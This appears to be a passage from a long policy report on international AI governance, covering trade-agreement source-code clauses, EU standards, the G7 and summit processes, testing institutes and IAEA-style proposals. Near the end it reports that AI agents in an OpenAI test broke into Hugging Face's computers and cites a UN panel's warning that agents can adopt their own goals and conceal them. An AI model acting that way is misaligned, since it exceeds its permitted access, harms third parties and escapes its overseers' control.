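The USMCA clause also protects algorithms expressed in source code. Meltzer notes that its exception is slightly narrower, because the regulator's demand must serve a "specific" investigation or proceeding.

Neither clause would stop a regulator from testing a foundation model. Without seeing the source code, a regulator can send the model thousands of questions through an API, count the dangerous answers and ask for records of the training data. A regulator would learn comparatively little from the code about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because most of what the model can do comes from its weights. It is less certain that a regulator could demand the weights, since the Australia-Singapore article does not mention them. A developer could argue that they are part of the protected software, but the argument looks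 weak because weights are numbers, not instructions.

Critics worry more about when regulators can inspect source code and who else can inspect it. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that source-code clauses could hamper the oversight of AI. A safety authority may want to examine every product of a certain type before it goes on sale, without suspecting any particular company. The word "specific" in the USMCA makes such a blanket demand hard to defend. The exceptions also mention public authorities and courts, but not independent researchers or private auditors.

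This last point creates a difficulty for Meltzer's plan, which relies on auditors to check models. If a state made an audit compulsory and the auditor needed the source code, the developer could object that an auditing firm is not a regulatory body. The state might get round this by having its regulator demand the code and share it with the auditor in confidence. Naming approved auditors in the exception would be simpler.

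The European Union's AI Act suggests that the conflict can be avoided in practice. Authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, but only after a reasoned request and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Such a request fits the Australia-Singapore exception well and probably the American one too. States can also write AI clauses without a source-code article, as the New Zealand-UK digital chapter shows.

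### Whether trade law favours exporters

The binding commitments on data and source code in these agreements mostly limit what governments can demand of companies. A state is therefore more likely to lose a case for regulating too strictly than for barely regulating. This is the critics' best argument, and the wording of the three agreements supports it.

Defenders of trade law reply that the exceptions protect reasonable regulation. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, disputed this in 2015 after counting 44 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions, only one of which had succeeded. That count may understate the protection the exceptions give, because governments seldom challenge a measure they expect a panel to uphold. Some governments also lost because of how they had applied a policy, which they could correct while keeping the policy.

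Meltzer's other answer is that each government would still choose how much risk to accept, as under the WTO's food agreement. But a government that restricts trade without enough evidence of risk can face retaliation, as the EU did over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The ruling did not deny the EU's right to aim for a very low level of risk. The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States put retaliatory duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year.

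Evidence of that kind is harder to produce for a foundation model than for beef. The most serious harms a model could cause may never have occurred, and a study of last year's model may not apply to this year's. The food agreement lets a government act provisionally on the information it has while it looks for more. Meltzer does not propose an equivalent for AI, but one would be a sensible addition to any agreement that made risk assessment compulsory.

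A small country with few trade lawyers might drop a good AI rule after a threatening letter from a larger trading partner, even though it would have won the case. A count of rulings would not include this harm.

### The record since 2023

The plan ran into trouble almost at once. The United States had invented the source-code rules and done more than any other country to spread them. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, a study of Singapore's digital agreements, notes that the United States claimed to have set a "gold standard", but that its role shrank after 2021, when Congress's grant of special negotiating authority to the president expired. In October 2023, a few weeks before Meltzer's paper appeared, the US Trade Representative withdrew support in the WTO's e-commerce talks for proposed rules on free data flows, data localisation and source code. Her office explained that Congress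 needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies, in effect accepting the critics' argument.

Meltzer had hoped these talks would produce commitments on those three subjects. In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the negotiations, published a text that covered none of them. It dealt with less contentious matters such as electronic signatures and online consumer protection, but the United States still declined to support it. Adding the text to the WTO's rulebook required the consent of every member, and India was among those that refused in the following months.

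Donald Trump's return to the presidency changed the American position again, but not back to Meltzer's. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against governments whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. This also uses trade policy to influence technology rules, but the United States alone decides what counts as unfair, and no panel reviews the decision first.

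The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which Meltzer expected to move faster than the G7, did not outlast the governments that built it. Its sixth ministerial meeting, held in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, was the last before the change of administration in Washington. The council released a second edition of its list of AI terms at that meeting. A forum that depends on two governments wanting to meet can stop when one loses interest. This gives some support to Meltzer's idea of writing results into treaties, although the council's most finished result was the list of terms.

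Trade agreements that mention AI have continued to multiply, mostly without the United States. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted nine with dedicated AI provisions. Six did not specify which international frameworks governments should follow. The other three, all involving the United Kingdom, referred to the OECD's AI principles or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. Khorana and Mahate used a broader definition and found AI-relevant rules in 16 agreements involving 50 countries. They examined rules on data privacy, data flows, open government data, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. These rules all affect who can build and sell AI, but they don't address whether a particular model is safe.

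Newer texts follow the same pattern. *Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2025), the digital chapter of India's agreement with the United Kingdom, lists AI first among seven "emerging technologies", which also include quantum technologies and digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects). Such a broad category is convenient for negotiators but makes a rule specific to foundation models less likely. In Australia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates (DFAT, *Digital Trade*), the parties "recognise the role of international standards", whereas Meltzer had wanted governments to base their regulations on those standards.

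The European Union has concluded a digital trade agreement with Singapore that contains an article on source code. Its "Right to Regulate" article comes before any of the trade rules. In an article for the Hinrich Foundation, Meltzer suggested that a planned digital agreement among Southeast Asian countries could also support cooperation on AI. Ministers from the region announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded that agreement.

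More ambitious ideas are still proposals. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) recommended adding AI governance principles to the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, and considering how to align them with the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a treaty with a different purpose. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026) offers governments a template to adapt, and its introduction rejects a "one-size-fits-all prescription". Templates help countries that lack specialist negotiators, but each adaptation makes the resulting agreements a little less uniform.

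Governments have put AI into trade agreements, as Meltzer proposed, but the clauses described here lack the firm commitments on risk assessment, audits and standards that his plan called for.

### European standards as a test

The EU is a good test of Meltzer's worry that regions would write their own AI standards, because it has experienced standards bodies, close ties to ISO and IEC, and a law that depends on standards.

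In May 2023, the European Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the necessary standards. They adopted the international standard on AI vocabulary as a European one but drafted a new text for quality management, even though ISO and IEC had published a standard for AI management systems in December 2023. They wrote their own because the international text was not built around the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, a reason close to the one Meltzer had given.

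His proposed trade commitment would probably not have changed this decision. It would have let Europe depart from an international standard if the regulator explained why, and European officials had a respectable reason. The commitment might have produced a clearer public explanation, but foreign companies would still have faced a separate European standard.

Writing separate standards also took time. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the draft on quality management went out for public comment only that October. Because the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as recruitment would begin by December 2027.

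Those standards concern high-risk systems, not foundation models as such. For foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers can use it to show compliance until European standards exist. A trade agreement that referred only to formal international standards would have left out the most detailed European guidance on the models Meltzer was writing about.

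## Linked forums instead of one authority

Meltzer's trade plan relied on forums such as the G7 to try out common practices first. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and two colleagues argue that governments should extend and connect the many overlapping forums that already deal with AI, instead of merging them under one authority. Two of the four had worked in such bodies. Cameron Kerry dealt with internet governance as an American official, and Andrew Wyckoff ran the OECD directorate responsible for its AI principles.

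### The case for a network

A foundation model's abilities can surprise even its developers, as happened when language models turned out to be good at writing code. Other companies can change a model after its release by training it further. Kerry and colleagues conclude that rules will need frequent revision, and that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow down a large central body.

To show that looser groups can move fast, they say that the response to ChatGPT produced the G7's work on generative AI, the White House commitments, the Bletchley Declaration and codes of conduct in six months. In fact, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration came eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That is still quick for diplomacy, but the results were voluntary promises, which are much easier to agree on than inspections.

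The paper also argues that overlap is useful. If two forums attempt the same job, one may succeed where the other stalls, and governments can then copy what worked. The history of the G7 code supports this view. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council had also agreed to develop a code of conduct for generative AI, but the council lapsed after the change of government in Washington, while the G7's code survived.

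Finally, Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded states to cooperate most deeply, so they would start with a small group of them and then widen it. For example, Japan raised AI at the G7 in 2016, the OECD adopted principles on it in 2019, and the G20 based a declaration on those principles. Members of a body that includes both the United States and China will agree on less, because both countries regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. For military AI, however, Kerry and colleagues think any broad agreement has to begin with those two countries.

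Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had forecast a similar outcome. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy has one, which includes treaties, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, development banks and a coalition of cities. For AI, Carnegie expects separate arrangements for scientific understanding, common standards, sharing the benefits and collective security.

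Such a system lets governments work on several problems at once and choose a different membership for each. Nearly every country has a stake in access to AI, for instance, but a group that tests the most capable models may need only the few governments with the expertise. The system also allows progress without a treaty, and Carnegie thinks treaties will be impossible on many AI issues for some time. But Carnegie presents the regime complex as what the world will probably get, and discusses its faults more than Kerry and colleagues do.

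### How well the internet analogy works

Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model because it has no central governing body. Loosely connected groups of engineers, companies and others write the technical rules, with limited government involvement. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, manages domain names, and its board now answers to "the stakeholders of the internet" instead of an American agency. The arrangement has lasted, which is good evidence that such groups can run a worldwide system without a treaty.

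The comparison is weaker for safety rules, because the internet's technical rules largely enforce themselves. Computers have to follow the common protocols to exchange data with each other, but a developer that ignores a safety code can still sell its model, and may reach the market before a more careful rival. Data can also take another route when one is blocked, whereas a government that refuses a testing duty at the G7 will not change its mind because the proposal moves to the OECD.

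The analogy with internet governance works better for technical standards and test methods, where everyone gains from doing things the same way. A network of forums can also include one authority with a narrow job. Even the internet has a single master list of top-level domains such as ".com", which ICANN coordinates.

The paper also refers to Metcalfe's law, which relates a network's effects to the square of the number of its connection points. Five forums have 10 possible pairwise links, while ten forums have 45. More links should spread information faster, but a small government may not have enough officials to attend the extra meetings and read the extra documents.

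Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's network effects magnified the spread of harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards because the original design was vulnerable. Adding safeguards late would be a bigger problem for open-weight models, because the safeguards may never reach copies people have already downloaded.

The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a warning, where discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation. The two papers can both be right, because engineers kept the protocols compatible while governments disagreed over free speech, privacy and state control. Rules for foundation models raise many similar political disputes, as Kerry and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say AI needs more involvement from policymakers than the internet did.

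### What the parts do

The network already has many parts. The five below matter most for foundation models, and only the convention is designed to bind states.

| Part | Task | Participants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct and OECD reporting framework | Describe good practice and publish companies' accounts of how they follow it | G7 members, 49 supporting governments, and companies that choose to report | Voluntary |
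| AI summits | Produce declarations and company promises | 28 countries signed in 2023 and 86 in 2026 | Voluntary |
| Network of government AI institutes | Agree on methods for testing models | Nine countries and the EU | No power over developers |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the research | More than 100 experts | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Binding on parties once in force |

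#### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

Under the G7 code, developers of advanced AI should, among other things, test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect model weights and help users recognise AI-generated content. At first nobody collected information on whether companies did this. The OECD completed a reporting framework in 2024 and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

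Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that a second version is in preparation and may include some of Brookings' recommendations for better disclosures. Asking every company the same questions makes them easier to compare. However, the companies report on themselves, and one that admitted its testing was weak would still have completed the form. A company that declines to report risks some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

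#### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, had a short guest list and focused narrowly on the safety of frontier models. China was among the 28 countries that signed its declaration. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, there were also more tangible results, as the United States and Britain announced government AI safety institutes and an international panel of experts began work on a scientific report. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to launch a network of such institutes. China attended but did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

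In *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (Brookings, October 2024), Meltzer and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, assessed the first two summits. They considered the institutes the most concrete result so far and thought the process would succeed only if it stayed focused on safety. They also called it "somewhat fragile" and wondered whether a second Trump administration would support it.

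The process did lose its focus. The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much broader agenda, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its statement. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke dismissively there of "hand-wringing about safety".

The latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India opened it to 300,000 people and focused on spreading the use of AI. *Time* described it as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and China as "all but absent".

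China and the United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations among the signatories, but found no concrete commitments in the text. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories only "take note" of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on access to AI.

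The United States signed while still opposing international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Brookings interprets the signature as possible openness to voluntary cooperation. That seems fair, though signing a text with no commitments is weak evidence of how much cooperation Washington would accept.

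The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries.

#### The network of institutes

The institutes' network, founded in November 2024, survived the political change better than the summits' safety agenda. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

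The network does technical work. If two institutes give the same model the same biology questions, but one allows a single attempt at each question and the other allows ten, the second will probably report a more capable model. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance on avoiding such problems, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings under which a model answers, the scoring, and "capability elicitation", or drawing out the best performance a model can give.

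This work is useful because governments can't agree on whether a model is too dangerous if their measurements differ. It is also slow by the industry's standards. The guidance appeared about twenty months after the network was founded. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would have increased nearly fifteenfold in that time. The guidance deals with testing, and common measurements don't settle what to do about a bad result. Meltzer and Triolo wrote in 2024 that the institutes were not regulators, and that a global network would need to agree on risk thresholds as well as testing.

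#### The International AI Safety Report

The expert panel announced at Bletchley, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced an interim report for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The experts summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards, but leave policy to governments. They discuss safeguards such as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if its model reaches a specified level of ability.

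The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the format of the International AI Safety Report. Meltzer and Triolo warn in their Brookings article that AI models change faster than the climate, so a panel on AI needs a quicker and perhaps less formal method. The report's experts have since published shorter updates between the full editions. Even so, the February 2026 edition came out five months before Kimi K3, too early to assess it.

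#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, takes a risk-based approach and is open to countries outside Europe. The convention has chapters on legal remedies, risk management and oversight, and it excludes national defence.

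In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Kerry and colleagues wrongly gave a total of 82. China and India have not signed. The EU has signed as a body, but no EU country has signed separately. A signature shows that a state supports a treaty, but only ratification commits the state to it. The EU became the first party to ratify the convention on 15 May 2026.

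The convention is not yet in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months later. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member countries.

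Foundation model developers are mostly private companies. The convention requires governments to address the risks that private companies create, but they can either apply its principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would carry out its obligations through its own AI Act, so ratification is unlikely to change much for companies there. The convention could matter more in a country that ratified it without already having an AI law.

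### Whether companies kept their promises

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu and two from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds for intolerable risk and not deploy a model that exceeded them. Meltzer and Triolo found these promises less specific than the White House commitments, which mention measures such as adversarial testing. They welcomed the idea of thresholds. But each company sets its own, so a company could keep its promise by choosing a lenient one.

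The record on publication is mixed. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but that August sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing its safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The two sides could disagree partly because the commitments were unclear about when a company had to publish, and no forum was responsible for deciding whether Google had complied.

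Jennifer Wang and colleagues made a more systematic check in 2025, scoring 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its promises to the White House. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies do, especially on security, where companies have good reason not to describe their defenses. Even so, outsiders could not confirm many of the promises two years after the first companies made them.

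Several companies have recently promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could provide better evidence. More than 100 researchers and others responded in September 2026 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators who have access but can't publish unwelcome findings would do little to show whether a company keeps its word. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses a similar concern.

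### Objections and replies

Critics of a network worry that governments will take each issue to the forum with the weakest requirements. The Carnegie Endowment calls this forum shopping and expects it particularly between rivals such as the United States and China. The summits provide some evidence for this, since China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and the United States refused to sign in Paris but signed a text without commitments in Delhi.

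A defender of the network can reply that a single authority would face the same reluctant governments. They could stay out or insist on weak rules for everyone, whereas a network at least lets willing states go further. This is a good answer about states but less convincing about companies, because a developer in a country with lax rules can publish weights that people download everywhere. Kerry and colleagues recognise that companies may exploit differences between national rules and set off a race to the bottom. They recommend making the rules interoperable, which would reduce the differences but would not ensure that the rules were strict enough.

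It is also unclear who is responsible for problems that none of the forums covers. If Singapore's institute found that a new American model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, the network's guidance would help other institutes repeat the test. But the guidance would not oblige the developer to withdraw the model, and the G7 code would leave that decision to the company. Several governments might act, or none might because each assumed that another would.

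Kerry and colleagues argue that having several forums guards against failure, since one can take over when another breaks down. But this redundancy only protects jobs that at least one forum already does. Carnegie suggests that governments negotiate shared principles at the outset so that the separate institutions complement each other. A more direct remedy would be to make one institute or secretariat responsible for receiving and passing on urgent warnings, much as ICANN has a single defined job in internet governance.

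Poorer countries have little influence in several of these forums. Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes. No African country has signed the Council of Europe convention, and Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. Kerry and colleagues defend starting with the G7 because its members have jurisdiction over many of the leading developers and the expertise to assess their models. Other countries can join later, as 49 governments did by supporting the G7 code. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI standards has members from 59 countries.

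However, countries that join later usually endorse a text that others wrote, and Kerry and colleagues accept that the G7 needs to reach out further. They also observe that many countries with little AI fear missing out on it more than they fear the technology itself. The Delhi summit reflected that priority. Including more countries may therefore shift the agenda from safety towards access, as well as make decisions more legitimate. Kerry and colleagues propose that the United Nations help organise support for poorer countries while other bodies do most of the practical work.

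Perhaps the most serious complaint is that nothing happens to those who break a promise. Carnegie replies that voluntary norms can become law over time, as has begun to happen. In Seoul in 2024, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and California law now requires large frontier developers to do so. But companies beyond the reach of such a law can still ignore what they signed. If Zhipu deployed a model above the threshold it had set itself, the Seoul commitments would not let the summit's hosts or the other signatories fine it.

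## A universal body: the United Nations, an atomic-agency model and China's proposal

Most states have no seat in the G7 or the network of testing institutes, and the AI summit with the widest participation, in New Delhi, ended without concrete commitments. A universal body would admit every state and keep working between meetings. Its supporters want it to do different things. Some want scientific advice that all governments can trust, and OpenAI's founders wanted inspectors. Many developing countries mainly want computing power and training.

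### The case for admitting every state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had warned that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome (UN News, 2026). China's government makes a similar case. President Xi Jinping described the organisation that China was founding the week of the Shanghai speech as an answer to the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

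In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts set up in October 2023, called the need for global governance "irrefutable". It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while only the G7 countries had joined all seven. Many more countries have since signed international texts on AI, including the New Delhi Declaration, but they may not have helped write them.

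Supporters also argue that the risk is shared, since a country that builds no frontier models can still be attacked with one. This is a good reason to consult all 193 UN members, but a universal body could do little about the risk without the United States and China, because the other 191 members could not control frontier development by themselves. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

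### Sharing the benefits

Many governments care more about obtaining AI than about restraining it. Consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports calls at the meeting for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries could build and govern AI as well as use it. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wanted existing promises "backed by financing & measurable progress".

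The financing is still small. The advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, and in February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for one. Split evenly among 100 countries, that would be $30 million each, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. It would buy more if spent on training, data and rented computing.

Access to a model may also achieve little by itself. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people need education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of AI. About 2.2 billion people are still offline.

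### The call for an atomic agency

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably require "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency). The new body would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models.

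The founders wanted the agency to concentrate on risks to human existence and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Less capable models would be exempt from this kind of regulation. Companies could first voluntarily follow the rules the future agency was likely to set, and individual governments could then make them compulsory.

Guterres said the next month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it. In its 2024 report, his advisory body did not recommend such an agency at that stage, but said that states might need one with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

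### How the IAEA finds and reports a breach

The IAEA began work in 1957. It carries out most of its inspections under agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires of states without nuclear weapons.

The state first declares its nuclear material, gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each one. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

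Checking a state's accounts of its nuclear material can't reveal a plant the state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol. Only in states that accept it, the protocol lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's Director General, who refers it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

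North Korea's case shows that the system can detect a suspect declaration and still fail to prevent a bomb. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once. Within a year, the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into two further sites. In April 1993 the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

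### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires expensive facilities, a lot of electricity and specialised equipment that few companies can make. An agency could therefore try to track chips and data centres, if it had a reliable way to inspect them.

The finished model is much less like uranium. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found every file there would still know nothing about copies elsewhere. Weights also emit no radiation and leave no dust that inspectors could detect. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, no state could even list the copies on its territory.

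AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure. An agency can measure training compute, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and a threshold based on the original cost would not cover the newer model.

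Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear energy than in foundation models. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90 percent, so a state has to enrich reactor fuel further to make a bomb. An army can use a foundation model without any such step.

The most serious political difference is who has to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises admit inspectors only to sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that followed this model would inspect nearly everyone except the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. OpenAI's founders wanted the agency to inspect the leading projects, so these two countries would have to accept more inspection than the nuclear powers ever did.

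An agency could instead inspect regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor each country's rules for frontier models and certify countries whose rules were good enough. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This would require fewer foreign inspectors inside laboratories and give importers a clear reason to join. The import ban would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

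### Four designs and their conflicts

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers including several from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the possible international tasks among four institutions rather than assigning them all to one agency.

| Institution | Task | Existing models for it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
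| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization | Slow rule-making, and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give members access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
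| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing researchers away from developers |

The most serious conflict is between spreading AI and controlling it. To succeed, the Collaborative would have to give many countries powerful models, but those models could also help attackers. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that have accepted safety rules. Either restriction would make the body less universal.

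Broad membership also makes it harder to act quickly, and Ho and colleagues accept that small groups of frontier or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks first. The Commission has a similar problem, because wide representation would make its findings more acceptable to governments but could hinder scientific consensus among its members.

The Safety Project needs both openness and secrecy. Its researchers could develop many tests using only an API, but they would need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and a developer might fear losing those weights. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and dividing up sensitive information. They do think some of the tasks would combine well, for example if the Commission also carried out safety research.

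### What exists in 2026

Three new bodies do parts of this work. None can inspect a developer or punish a state, and all three leave out military AI.

| Body | Members | Powers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals for three years | Publishes assessments without recommending policy | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members, companies and other groups | Holds discussions, which its co-chairs summarise | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
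| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | Coordinates policy, training and joint projects | Members' contributions, approved donations and project income |

#### The UN scientific panel

Governments agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules almost a year later, in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly set no budget, but relied on existing UN staff and asked states, companies and foundations for contributions, which must be public.

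The General Assembly adopted those rules without a vote, but it appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

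In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident from that summer. During a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) broke into the computers of the hosting platform Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

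This brief is good evidence that a UN body can work quickly. It appeared, unedited, about two months after the incident, and the UN had no right to review or approve the findings. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government representatives approve the most important summaries line by line. But the AI panel's job is to assess existing research, and the General Assembly gave it no power to demand records from a company, so it has much less authority than an IAEA inspector investigating missing plutonium.

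Independence also has a drawback, because governments may ignore findings they had no part in approving. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

#### The Global Dialogue

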